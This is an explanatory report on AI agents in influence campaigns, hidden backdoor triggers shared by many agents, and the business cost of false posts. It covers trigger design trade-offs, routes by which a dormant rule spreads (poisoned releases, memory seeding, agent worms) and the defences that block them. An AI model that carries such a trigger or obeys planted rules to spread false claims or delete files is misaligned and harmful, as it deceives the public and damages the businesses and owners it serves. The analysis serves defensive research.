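Someone who controls 1,000 agents may not have to tell each one what to do. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They simulated a social network in which some language-model agents played ordinary users and others belonged to an influence campaign with a message to promote.

The researchers varied how much the campaign's agents knew about one another:

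- **Shared goal:** Every campaign agent had the same aim, but none knew which other agents shared it.
- **Known teammates:** The agents also knew who was on their side.
- **Joint decisions:** The agents discussed their strategy and voted on it.

The researchers then measured how densely the campaign agents were connected, how often they reciprocated each other's interactions, how similar their posts were and how close together in time they amplified the same content. They also tracked how quickly the campaign's hashtags spread. Coordination increased as the agents became more organised. Surprisingly, agents coordinated nearly as well when they knew who their teammates were as when they discussed and voted.

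"Without direction" here means only that nobody told an agent to repost a particular message at a particular time. A person still chose the goal and told the agents who their teammates were. If real agents behave the same way, an investigator might find a suspicious pattern of reposts but no orders behind it. A list of friendly accounts in each agent's system prompt could be enough to produce that pattern.

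*IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) ran influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents on a simulated platform that records who saw what. The simulated users' beliefs changed according to rules the experimenter had set. The system is therefore useful for studying how a campaign unfolds and for testing defences, but it can't be used to estimate how many real customers would believe a story about Tarnbrook.

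### Fake journalists and a fake think tank

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got more attention through other people's publications than through their own social media accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines" and the Russian one "Dark Clark". Both used ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the invented names, starting in July 2025. The operation used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches to editors. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

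The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted relatively few likes, views or replies. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operation looked to OpenAI like a service for hire, although the company couldn't identify who ran it. A competitor could therefore pay to have the same methods used against a business.

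The Russian operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Most of the centre's publications seemed to be the recruits' own research. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, but also to produce forged leaks and scripts for fake recordings. Some of the false claims spread so far that officials had to deny them.

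In reports they wrote with ChatGPT, the operators said their most successful trick was to pose as a regional education authority in Peru and persuade schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place. A Polish news report followed, and then a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

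OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found, because a politician had responded publicly. It also found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are unreliable evidence of their influence. Across the campaigns it examined, placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than posting through fake accounts.

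OpenAI mainly sees how people use its own models, so it might see no sign of an operation that runs DeepSeek on its own machines, as IntelEye did. OpenAI's findings are therefore limited evidence about campaigns run entirely by agents.

### How much attention the accounts received

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, were posting about American AI and energy policy, the subject that had made the announcement newsworthy. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) used the case to repeat a rule from years of studying such networks, that evidence of the effort behind a network isn't evidence of its impact.

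DiResta's main example, from 2022, is a set of six networks that Twitter had removed. Three were linked to China and three to Iran, and all were trying to influence the US midterm elections. Together they had posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, so an average would hide the fact that most tweets failed and very few succeeded.

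These networks predate ChatGPT, and better writing might have helped them, but the few figures for later campaigns are also low. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an operation that tried to flood Facebook comment sections. Most of the comments that investigators found had no replies, likes or shares, and the rest had only single-digit numbers. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. Category 2 means the operation was active on several platforms, but few real people seemed to be sharing its content.

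According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), a network of probably fake accounts with links to China spread a false rumour that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found no sign that the wider operation had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. As the target of the rumour, OpenAI had an interest in playing it down, but the other cases had similar results.

The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to the size of its audience. According to the campaign group Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the network's 31 carefully made Iranian personas on Instagram, an average of at least 2,500 followers each. The fox8 botnet had 1,140 accounts, 37 times as many, but roughly the same total following. Its 84,000 or so followers included other fox8 bots,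 and anyone who followed several bots was counted more than once. Some of the Iranian network's followers may also have been fake, and the two platforms work differently, but an operator who wants to start a rumour might do better with a few popular accounts than with thousands of obscure ones.

Engagement can understate a botnet's influence because many people read posts without liking them, especially worrying comments under a company's advertisement. It can also overstate that influence because botnets can like and answer their own posts. The public record contains only the networks that somebody caught, so it could be missing operations that blended in well.

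### Whether it changes anyone's mind

Propaganda that reaches people doesn't necessarily persuade them. Language models can increase the amount and quality of propaganda, but *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats its effect on public opinion as an open question.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment that came close to testing a topic trigger on real people. The 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

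The small effect is reassuring about slow, hidden slants like those Yan and colleagues trained into Alpaca, but less so about rumours. The participants may already have had opinions about economic policy, while few people have a firm opinion about whether Tarnbrook pays refunds. A false report could also change what people do without changing any deeper attitude. The experiment used private conversations with one chatbot, so it didn't test what happens when many apparently independent accounts make the same claim.

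Some propagandists may be trying to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, write that this is now the main aim of Russian operations. Jackson interviewed Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose team followed invented stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches.

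Searches are a useful measure because they can capture people who neither liked nor shared a post. Someone who looks up "Tarnbrook refunds" may be quite sceptical of the story and still wait for an answer before ordering a kettle.

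## Many agents that share one trigger

The people behind fox8 and the agent-run campaigns of 2026 controlled their own accounts, so they could change what the accounts posted at any time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) had already described users directing large numbers of social media bots with the company's models. A hidden trigger is mostly a handicap for this kind of operator. They would have to choose the false story before training the model and train it again to revise the story, whereas they could edit a system prompt in seconds. The main benefit would be concealment, since an investigator who obtained the system prompts would find nothing in them about Tarnbrook.

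A hidden trigger is much more useful to someone who doesn't control the accounts. It could make agents with unconnected owners spread the same story, and a platform looking for a common operator wouldn't find one.

Many people now run agents that an attacker might want to use. *Governance by Design* (2026) estimates from web traffic and downloads that OpenClaw had more than 2 million monthly users in March 2026. These users run models from several developers, so a backdoor in one model would reach only some of them. But a skill, an add-on that gives an agent instructions and code for a new task, can work with many models. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to OpenClaw's public library, and the second most downloaded skill there lets agents find and install others by themselves. Matsuoka cites a survey of 98,380 skills in two public libraries that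 confirmed 157 as malicious, more than half of them from one source. The survey found data theft and hijacked agents, but no network of agents waiting for a signal.

Moltbook's agents can already be triggered together without a backdoor, because they all keep downloading the same instruction file from the site. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that they do this every 30 minutes, so if the file included an instruction to post about Tarnbrook, most running agents would receive it within half an hour. However, anyone could read that instruction, whereas a trigger hidden in a model's weights would be much harder to find.

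### Rare phrases and common topics

Choosing between a rare phrase and a common topic is harder when many agents share the trigger, because each agent is another chance for the rule to activate by accident. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, measured accidental activation in three open-weight models with backdoors that leaked private data. All the triggers worked at least 94% of the time, but single-word triggers also activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary queries, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for combinations of two or three words.

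Suppose social media posts accidentally triggered agents at the lowest of those rates, 0.1%. An agent that read 1,000 posts a day would misfire about once a day, which its owner might dismiss as a mistake. But 10,000 such agents would produce about 10,000 false posts a day, all making the same claim about the same company. To keep the whole group below one misfire a day, the attacker would need a rate under one in ten million posts. Zhang and Pei tested 5,000 ordinary queries per configuration, far too few to measure a rate that low.

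Very common words make worse triggers. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor triggered by an everyday word was active in 61% of tests without the trigger, compared with 2% to 3% for rare words.

Researchers knew about this trade-off before chatbots. *BadNL* (2020), which studied text classifiers, found that frequent trigger words were harder to detect but caused more accidental activations. *BFClass* (2021) showed that rare triggers stand out when a defender compares how often each word appears in the training data with the labels it appears beside. This method requires the training data, which a developer may have but someone who downloaded a finished adapter usually doesn't.

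If the trigger were a common topic such as refunds, the agents would start spreading the story on their first day, before they had any followers, and their owners would have many chances to notice. A common topic therefore suits a mild slant, like those in the model-spinning experiments, better than a false claim that anyone can check with the company.

An attacker who uses a rare phrase can choose the day it appears, but the agents wouldn't all respond at once. Suppose a site publishes 1,000 posts a day and each agent visits every four hours to read the 25 newest. Those 25 posts cover about 36 minutes, so only 15% of the agents would see a single post containing the phrase. The attacker would have to keep posting it, and an odd phrase that keeps appearing attracts attention. The agents' schedules may also be irregular. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026)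 cites an analysis of Moltbook in which the planned four-hour rhythm did not show up reliably in the agents' posts.

A date would synchronise the agents better than a phrase, since they can all check the date and nobody has to post anything. But most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned failed to learn a date trigger. A date also fixes the timing of the attack in advance, which is inconvenient for the attacker if Tarnbrook is in the news for something else that week.

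### When other people learn the phrase

Anthropic unintentionally showed how one phrase can affect software run by many unconnected people. It published a test phrase that made its Claude models stop answering, so that developers could check how their programs handled a refusal. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that anyone could stop a Claude-based program by getting the phrase into text it read. If the program saved the conversation and reloaded it, Claude kept refusing until somebody removed the phrase. *Blocking Claude* describes people putting the phrase in web pages to keep Claude from reading them.

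Anthropic had documented this feature, and it made the model stop rather than lie, so it wasn't a backdoor. The remedies for a backdoor would be similar, though. Frichette advised developers to filter the phrase out of everything the model reads, and by May 2026 Anthropic had changed its service so that the phrase no longer worked. Anthropic could do this for everyone because it runs the models itself. If thousands of people had downloaded a backdoored model, each of them would have to add a filter or replace the file.

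Filtering works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. If the trigger were the topic of refunds, a filter could protect an account by removing every post about refunds, but the account could then no longer discuss them.

Matsuoka argues that an attacker can't rely on keeping the trigger secret. Defenders may reconstruct it, an insider may leak it, or another attacker may discover it. The same trigger works on every copy of the affected model.

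### Three routes to many agents

Matsuoka calls the scenario of many agents sharing a dormant rule "Order 66", after a command in *Star Wars*. Clone soldiers in the story carry hidden implants that make them turn on their commanders when they hear a short order. The order can be public because only the implants have to be secret. In Matsuoka's version, the trigger makes the agents delete files, code and backups.

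The rule could reach the agents by three routes. The simplest is to plant it in a popular model, adapter or skill before release and broadcast the trigger later. Das and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, who uploads a backdoored model to a public hub, and a user who might check the model with a test of general knowledge. The clean model answered 46% of the questions correctly, and most of the backdoored models scored within five percentage points of it, so the user would have had little warning from the test.

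The agents may also pick up the rule after people install them, from shared memory, settings or something they read. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) showed in a laboratory that comments in a social media feed could enter agents' memories and bias their later answers on a topic. An attacker can plant the rule weeks before activating it, which makes each step look less suspicious.

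The remaining route is a worm, in which each compromised agent passes the rule to others. According to Matsuoka, *AgentWorm* (2026) reports spreading a message this way between OpenClaw agents on an isolated test system, with an overall success rate of 63% in 2,250 trials. Running the agents in a sandbox, which kept them from changing their own startup files, stopped the full chain of infection. None of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could examine had the sandbox turned on.

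An attacker may not need a worm on an open social network. *Mind Viruses* (2026) points out that any post on Moltbook can reach any agent, so flooding the site with automated posts might be easier than getting agents to pass on an idea. It rates the current threat from self-spreading ideas as minimal. Agents may also slow the spread by warning each other. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw warnings, although a warning doesn't show that any agent ignored the instruction.

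### The conditions for an attack

Matsuoka lists six conditions that every route requires. They describe destructive actions, but most have a rough equivalent for an agent that posts.

| Condition | For an agent that deletes files | For an agent that posts |
|---|---|---|
| Implant (*I*) | The agent has the hidden rule | The same |
| Dormancy (*D*) | The rule lasts until the attacker needs it | The same |
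| Trigger (*T*) | Something the agent observes activates the rule | The same |
| Authority (*A*) | The surrounding software lets the agent delete things | The account can publish without approval |
| Target (*W*) | Valuable files are within reach | The posts reach people whose decisions matter to the company |
| Failed recovery (*U*) | Nobody contains or repairs the damage in time | The story spreads faster than the platform and the company can respond |

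If *C* stands for all six together, the three routes are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{release}} &= C \land R_I \land R_T \\
Q_{\text{seeding}} &= C \land R_S \land R_T \\
Q_{\text{worm}} &= C \land R_P
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". Each *R* is a yes-or-no condition that holds when the tampered release (*R*ᵢ), the later seeding (*R*ₛ), the trigger (*R*ₜ) or the spread between agents (*R*ₚ) reaches enough agents. Multiplying success rates from different experiments would therefore not give the probability of an attack.

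An agent's authority to delete is much easier to restrict than its authority to post. A program outside the model can block every request to delete a backup, regardless of why the model made it. The shopping account exists to post, so a program would have to block only the false posts, which would require checking whether Tarnbrook was paying refunds. The operator could approve each post by hand or set a daily limit. A limit wouldn't help much against a large group, since 1,000 agents posting once each would still publish the story 1,000 times.

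The target is also less definite. A false post has no effect unless someone reads it, whereas an agent with the right password can delete a file without an audience. Deleting the post also doesn't bring back a customer who has already bought a kettle elsewhere, while a company can restore a deleted file from a backup.

Matsuoka rules out autonomous deletion for a model that can only chat, but lists manipulated text among the remaining harms. Agents that spread misinformation on social media do their harm through such text.

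The biggest difference is that a rumour can keep spreading without the compromised agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a similar problem in financial systems, where isolating compromised agents doesn't help if healthy agents are reacting to false information in a shared environment. Even if a platform suspended every account with the Tarnbrook adapter, customers and unaffected bots could keep repeating the refund story.

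### Controls that would block every route

Matsuoka works out the smallest sets of conditions that a defender would have to prevent to block all three routes:

- Any one of the six shared conditions.
- The delivery of the trigger and the spread between agents.
- The tampered release, the later seeding and the spread between agents.

Every route requires all six shared conditions, so preventing any one of them blocks every route. If the defender can't do that, stopping the trigger from reaching the agents blocks the release and seeding routes but not the worm. Checking every release doesn't stop seeding or the worm. Scanning models for backdoors, filtering posts and isolating agents from one another would therefore each be incomplete on its own.

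For destructive agents, Matsuoka prefers controls that don't depend on recognising the hidden rule, such as strict permissions and backups the agents can't alter. Fewer such controls exist for posting agents. Stopping the trigger is also harder than the second set suggests. If the trigger is a date, there is no message to intercept, and if it is a company's name, agents can encounter it in the news every day. In either case, a defender would need the third set or one of the shared conditions.

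Cleaning up one agent at a time may not work if the rule can spread between agents. *Mind Viruses* warns that once a large share of agents carries an idea, their owners may have to reset most of them at once, or the remaining carriers will pass it back to the agents that were reset.

Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the whole sequence, and no confirmed learned backdoor in the weights of any publicly released model. The closest event on the release route was in July 2025, when an attacker slipped a destructive instruction into an official version of Amazon's Q coding assistant. A syntax error stopped the instruction from running, and it had no dormant trigger. Matsuoka warns against adding such cases together, because evidence for each step doesn't show that anyone has completed the sequence.

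### How many posts a rumour could produce

The number of compromised agents sets only the starting point for a rumour. Suppose they publish *S* posts, each of which leads to an average of *R* further posts by other people or bots. Those posts lead to more at the same rate, so the expected total is:

$$
S + SR + SR^2 + SR^3 + \cdots = \frac{S}{1-R} \qquad (0 \leq R < 1)
$$

The inputs below are assumptions, not measurements of any network.

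| Initial posts (*S*) | Further posts per post (*R*) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 10,000 |

Doubling the number of initial posts doubles the total, but raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five. An attacker might therefore gain more from a story that people want to repeat than from more agents. The row with *R* = 0.01 may be closest to many of the botnets that researchers have caught, since most of those botnets' posts got no response.

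The formula also shows how much a quick response could prevent. Counting the initial posts as the first round, 94% of the expected posts have appeared after four rounds if *R* is 0.5, but only 34% if *R* is 0.9. A rumour with a higher *R* produces more posts in total, but a company that replies after the same number of rounds does so when a larger share of them is still to come.

This is a simple branching process, a model in which each item produces a random number of new ones. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020) notes that researchers have used the formula for the expected total to predict the size of cascades, although some have had to modify the basic model to fit their data. According to *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023), such models may suit the first stages of a cascade on Twitter. *R* is likely to fall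 later as people lose interest or see a correction. The formula does not apply if *R* is 1 or more, and the expected number of posts keeps growing for as long as *R* stays that high.

### How a rule could spread between agents

A similar calculation applies to a worm, but it counts newly compromised agents instead of posts. Matsuoka uses two classes. Networked agents can send messages or write to shared memory, while more isolated agents only use some of what the networked ones produce. All the numbers are invented for illustration:

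$$
B_{\text{before}} =
\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
B_{\text{after}} =
\begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0.08 \\ 0.10 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The top row gives the average numbers of networked and isolated agents that one compromised networked agent compromises before somebody removes it. The bottom row gives the corresponding averages for a compromised isolated agent. "Before" and "after" refer to adding security controls.

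Before the controls, neither class can sustain the spread alone, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. Together they can. If 100 networked agents carry the rule, they compromise 75 networked and 40 isolated agents, or 115 in all. Those compromise about 126, and the next round is about 138. The long-run growth per round is the matrix's spectral radius, *ρ*, which for a two-by-two matrix with entries *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row is:

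$$
\rho = \frac{a + d + \sqrt{(a-d)^2 + 4bc}}{2}
$$

This gives 1.092 before the controls, so each round is eventually about 9% larger than the last. After the controls, it gives 0.381, and the same 100 agents lead to 43 new compromises in the first round, about 17 in the second and about 6 in the third. The expected total, including the original 100, is about 170.

The improvement comes from isolating messages, holding imported material for checks, preventing agents from changing their startup files and removing compromised agents sooner. Each entry in the matrix is a contact rate multiplied by the time an agent stays active and by the chances that the message arrives, works and persists, so halving any factor halves the entry. In this example, reducing only the two cross-class entries to their "after" values would lower *ρ* to 0.775, enough to stop the spread.

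*AgentWorm* projects 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per compromised agent, well above the threshold of 1 needed to keep spreading. The actual number could be very different, because the projection multiplies measured success rates of 40% to 84% by an assumed five contacts per agent. With one contact per agent, it would be 0.40 to 0.84, and the spread would die out.

Even a very low *ρ* does not protect against a rule that the agents already share. Matsuoka's matrix leaves out common releases and broadcasts because they don't depend on agents infecting one another. If 10,000 people had installed the Tarnbrook adapter, the controls that reduced *ρ* to 0.381 would not stop their accounts from responding to the phrase.

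## What false posts have cost businesses

A 2025 British study estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million out of banks. The estimate was calculated from survey answers, and nobody in the study moved any money. If the estimate is right, a false story could do serious damage to a business even if most of the posts failed.

Share prices have fallen sharply after false posts, though some of these falls lasted only minutes. Lasting losses have been much harder to trace to a post. Nobody has publicly linked any of these events to a triggered model, so they are evidence of what false posts can cost businesses, whoever spreads them.

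### The bank-run study

Say No to Disinfo, a research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm, used generative AI to simulate a disinformation campaign against banks. ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) describes the material as false headlines, fake websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money wasn't safe. According to the German site Basic Thinking (2025), some of the websites imitated established news outlets, and memes hinted at problems with particular banks.

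The researchers showed this material to 500 UK residents. Tech Monitor reports that 60.8% said they were likely to move their money (33.6% extremely likely and 27.2% somewhat likely). About 60% said they would share the information with one to three people, and another 20% with more than three.

For a random sample of 500, the margin of error on the 60.8% would be about four percentage points. A bigger problem than the sample size is that 60.8% is a total, not an increase, so it may include people who would have said they were likely to move their money anyway, for instance to get a better interest rate. Ticking a box is also much easier than moving a bank account.

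The OECD keeps a database of harm involving AI. Its entry *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the study as a hazard rather than an incident because no bank run took place.

### From £10 to £1 million

The estimate multiplies three numbers:

$$
D = n \times q \times b
$$

*D* is the amount of money moved, *n* is the number of people who see the false material, *q* is the share of them who move their money, and *b* is the average balance. According to Tech Monitor, the researchers projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw an average of £8,267 each. If each advert reaches one person, this gives:

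$$
1{,}000 \times 0.405 \times £8{,}267 \approx £3.3 \text{ million}
$$

Of every 1,000 people surveyed, 608 said they were likely to move their money. The projection of 405 is two thirds of that, so it allows for some people not doing what they said.

With sharing, the projected total rises to £10.7 million. One way to get this number is to assume that the 60% who would tell one to three people tell two each, and that the 20% who would tell more tell five each. The original 1,000 viewers then pass the story to 2,200 others. If all 3,200 people react like the survey respondents, they move £10.7 million.

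The last step is the price of advertising. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025), a Reuters report, explains that the researchers combined average deposits with the cost of social media adverts and estimates of their reach. Moving £1 million takes about 121 average accounts. At a rate of 40.5%, that means reaching about 300 people, so £10 would have to buy 300 views, or about £33 per 1,000. If the estimate includes sharing, the price could be as high as £107 per 1,000. Neither price seems implausibly low, so the main doubt is about *q*.

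### If few people do what they say

The next table changes only how many of the 608 people act. It keeps the advertising price at £33 per 1,000 views and excludes sharing.

| Share who act | People per 1,000 viewers | Deposits moved per 1,000 viewers | Deposits moved per £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds, as in the study | 405 | £3.3 million | £1 million |
| 10% | 61 | £503,000 | £150,000 |
| 1% | 6 | £50,000 | £15,000 |
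| 0.1% | 0.6 | £5,000 | £1,500 |

There is no good evidence for choosing one of these rows over the others. The true rate could be very low, because survey respondents have to look at the material before answering, while most people scroll past an advert.

Even in the bottom row, the attacker spends only £10 on adverts to move £1,500 in deposits. The bank isn't £1,500 worse off, though, because it no longer owes the customer that money. It has to replace the deposit with other funding, and if that costs two percentage points more in interest, the bank pays an extra £30 a year. The serious danger is that so many people withdraw at once that the bank runs out of cash.

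Suppose a bank has £1 billion in deposits and 121,000 customers with average balances. If only 1% of those who say they would move their money really do so, showing the story to every customer would move about £6 million, or 0.6% of deposits. Buying more adverts wouldn't help the attacker, because they would only reach the same people again. Under the study's own assumption, the same campaign would move £405 million, which could well be fatal. Whether the campaign is an expensive nuisance or causes the bank to fail therefore depends on what share of people follow through, which nobody has measured.

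The answers about sharing are also hard to believe. If each person told 2.2 others and they did the same, *R* in the rumour formula would be 2.2, and almost any false story about a bank would spread until there was nobody left to tell. Posts from known botnets haven't spread like this. The study's total of £10.7 million is consistent with a single round of sharing, which avoids this problem but doesn't make the answers more reliable.

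*Bank Run, Interrupted* uses a language model to simulate depositors who see a viral panic post, some of whom also get a message from their bank. The resulting withdrawal rates are used in a model of how withdrawals spread through a network. This represents contagion better than a single multiplier does. The author checked the simulated answers against human benchmarks, but the simulation can't establish how many real depositors would go through with a withdrawal.

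Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the financial technology company Revolut, told Reuters that such an event was unlikely but possible, which seems a fair reading of the study.

### Twitter and the run on Silicon Valley Bank

Worries about social media and bank runs grew after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning.

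The bad news about the bank was true, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with an average of 41% at large US banks, so many customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. The Federal Reserve concluded that social media appeared to have fuelled the run, along with a close network of investors and technology firms that withdrew their money together.

Twitter's effect on the run is hard to measure, because people also tweet about a bank when its shares fall. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much people had tweeted about each bank before the run, then compared the banks' share prices during it. In the June 2023 version, the third of banks with the most earlier discussion lost 6.6 percentage points more of their market value than the others. A revision in August 2025 reduced the difference to 4.3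 points.

Twitter mattered most for banks that were already in trouble. In the 2023 version, among banks that combined many uninsured deposits with large unrealised losses, those with the most Twitter activity lost about 30% of their market value between 6 and 14 March, compared with 15% for those with little activity. Cookson and colleagues also found that the number of tweets in the previous four hours predicted hourly share price losses, which is some evidence that tweets weren't just following prices.

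The two versions differ on whether the tone of the tweets mattered. In 2023 the researchers reported that negative tweets led to immediate falls in share prices. In the revised abstract, they say that negative sentiment did not amplify the risk of a run but attention did, particularly when people retweeted a post widely. If the later result is right, accounts could harm a weak bank by drawing attention to it, without saying anything false.

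Cookson and colleagues found clear examples of misinformation spreading during the run, although they also describe retweets as often informative. From 8 to 13 March, users posted 6,528 tweets about Silicon Valley Bank that contained words associated with a run, such as "withdraw", about five times as many as for First Republic, the next bank on the list, which failed on 1 May.

According to Tech Monitor, the British study cited bots and coordinated campaigns as factors that helped speed up First Republic Bank's fall. The tweet counts show that people were discussing a run on the bank, but they don't show that bots started the discussion or led anyone to withdraw money.

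### Who withdrew the money

Share prices measure bank runs only indirectly. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) instead used confidential records of payments between US banks. They counted a run when a bank's net outflow in one day was more than five standard deviations above its usual level. By this measure, 22 banks suffered a run in March 2023, and two of them failed.

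The amount of money leaving these banks rose much more than the number of payments, so a few large depositors must have withdrawn most of it. The researchers saw almost no sign of a run in the system that handles smaller payments, but they can't rule out that ordinary customers would have followed later if the government hadn't guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks on 12 March.

This makes Silicon Valley Bank a poor guide to the British survey, whose typical customer has a balance of £8,267. Deposit insurance covers that in full in both Britain and the United States. The companies that pulled their money out of Silicon Valley Bank stood to lose millions, and they were reacting to a real loss that the bank had announced.

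The payment records are also a reason to be careful with Cookson and colleagues' results, because only nine of the thirty banks that lost more than 20% of their share value suffered a run. But Cookson and colleagues also found that Twitter exposure made deposit outflows worse at banks with the classic weaknesses, so their evidence doesn't rest on share prices alone.

Technology may not be why the 2023 runs were so fast, either. *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) points out that Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, lost 30% of its deposits in ten days in 1984. There is little sign that slow technology was why depositors took days to withdraw their money then or in 2008. The more unusual feature of the 2023 runs was how similar and closely connected the depositors were.

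Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Fed, reported in 2024 that the abnormal withdrawals lasted only two days. Cipriani and colleagues found that the average surviving bank had recovered its lost deposits by the end of June, but had to pay significantly higher interest rates to do so. That extra interest is a lasting cost that is not included in a count of withdrawn deposits.

Tarnbrook has no depositors, but it may have suppliers who deliver kettles now and expect payment in 60 days. Like the technology firms in California, these suppliers are few, are owed large sums and probably talk to one another. A rumour that Tarnbrook has stopped paying refunds could make them think it is running out of money. If they all demanded payment in advance, the company could be in difficulty even if no shopper had believed the rumour.

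### The hacked Associated Press account in 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The tweet went out at 1:08 p.m. in Washington. The Dow Jones index of US shares immediately fell from 14,697 to 14,554 but recovered within five minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare*. AP issued a correction at 1:12 p.m., The Washington Times (2013) reported, and shares ended the day about 1% higher.

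During those few minutes, the S&P 500, a broader index, lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, another Reuters report. That figure is the fall in price multiplied by all the shares in the index, most of which nobody sold, so it doesn't measure what the tweet cost investors. People who didn't trade during the fall lost nothing, while someone who sold $10,000 of shares at the bottom of the Dow's 0.98% fall lost about $98, and the buyer gained about as much when the price recovered.

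Some traders blamed automated trading for both the fall and the rebound. If they were right, some of the trading was done by software reacting to the tweet, so the tweet could have moved prices without persuading anybody.

The correction worked quickly because the facts were easy to check. AP knew it had not written the tweet, and the White House could say the president was fine. Tarnbrook could also deny the refund story within minutes, but a customer can't easily verify the denial except by returning something.

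The tweet was also powerful because it came from AP's real account, which had nearly 2 million followers. The same sentence from an obscure account would probably have had little effect.

Finding the culprits took much longer than correcting the tweet. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group supporting President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice later announced charges against members of the group. KSL's *2 Syrian nationals indicted in pro-Assad hacking scheme* reports that a grand jury then indicted two men, who were still at large and probably in Syria. A third person had pleaded guilty in 2016, three years after the tweet, to playing a limited role.

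### The fake Eli Lilly account in 2022

The drug company Eli Lilly makes insulin, which many Americans struggle to afford. On 10 November 2022, an account with the company's name and logo tweeted: "We are excited to announce insulin is free now." The account looked official because it had a blue tick, which used to mark verified accounts but which Twitter had just started selling for $8 a month (Fortune, 2022).

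The tweet appeared at 1:36 p.m. Eastern time and stayed up for several hours, according to 340B Report, a news site that covers drug pricing. Lilly apologised from its real account late that afternoon. Its shares fell about 4% to $352.36 the next day, a Friday (Buntz, 2022, *Lilly stock dips after fake Twitter profile makes bogus insulin announcement*). They were at about $355 on Monday.

Many people concluded that the tweet had caused the fall. Advisory Board published an article titled *How a fake tweet cost Eli Lilly billions* (2022). Tech Newsday's *Eli Lilly’s stock falls after fake blue-check tweet* (2022) claimed that shareholders had believed the tweet and rushed to sell. This is unlikely, because by Friday morning Lilly had already announced that the account was fake.

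Other drug companies' shares fell on the same day, including Novo Nordisk by 3.5% and Sanofi by 3.4%. Economists usually allow for this by subtracting the return on comparable shares, which leaves the abnormal return:

$$
\text{AR} = R_{\text{Lilly}} - R_{\text{rivals}} = -4.0\% - (-3.45\%) = -0.55\%
$$

By this rough calculation, only about half a percentage point of Lilly's fall was specific to Lilly. Semafor reported a fall of more than 5%, which would raise the Lilly-specific part to at least 1.5 points. Share prices often move that much for no obvious reason.

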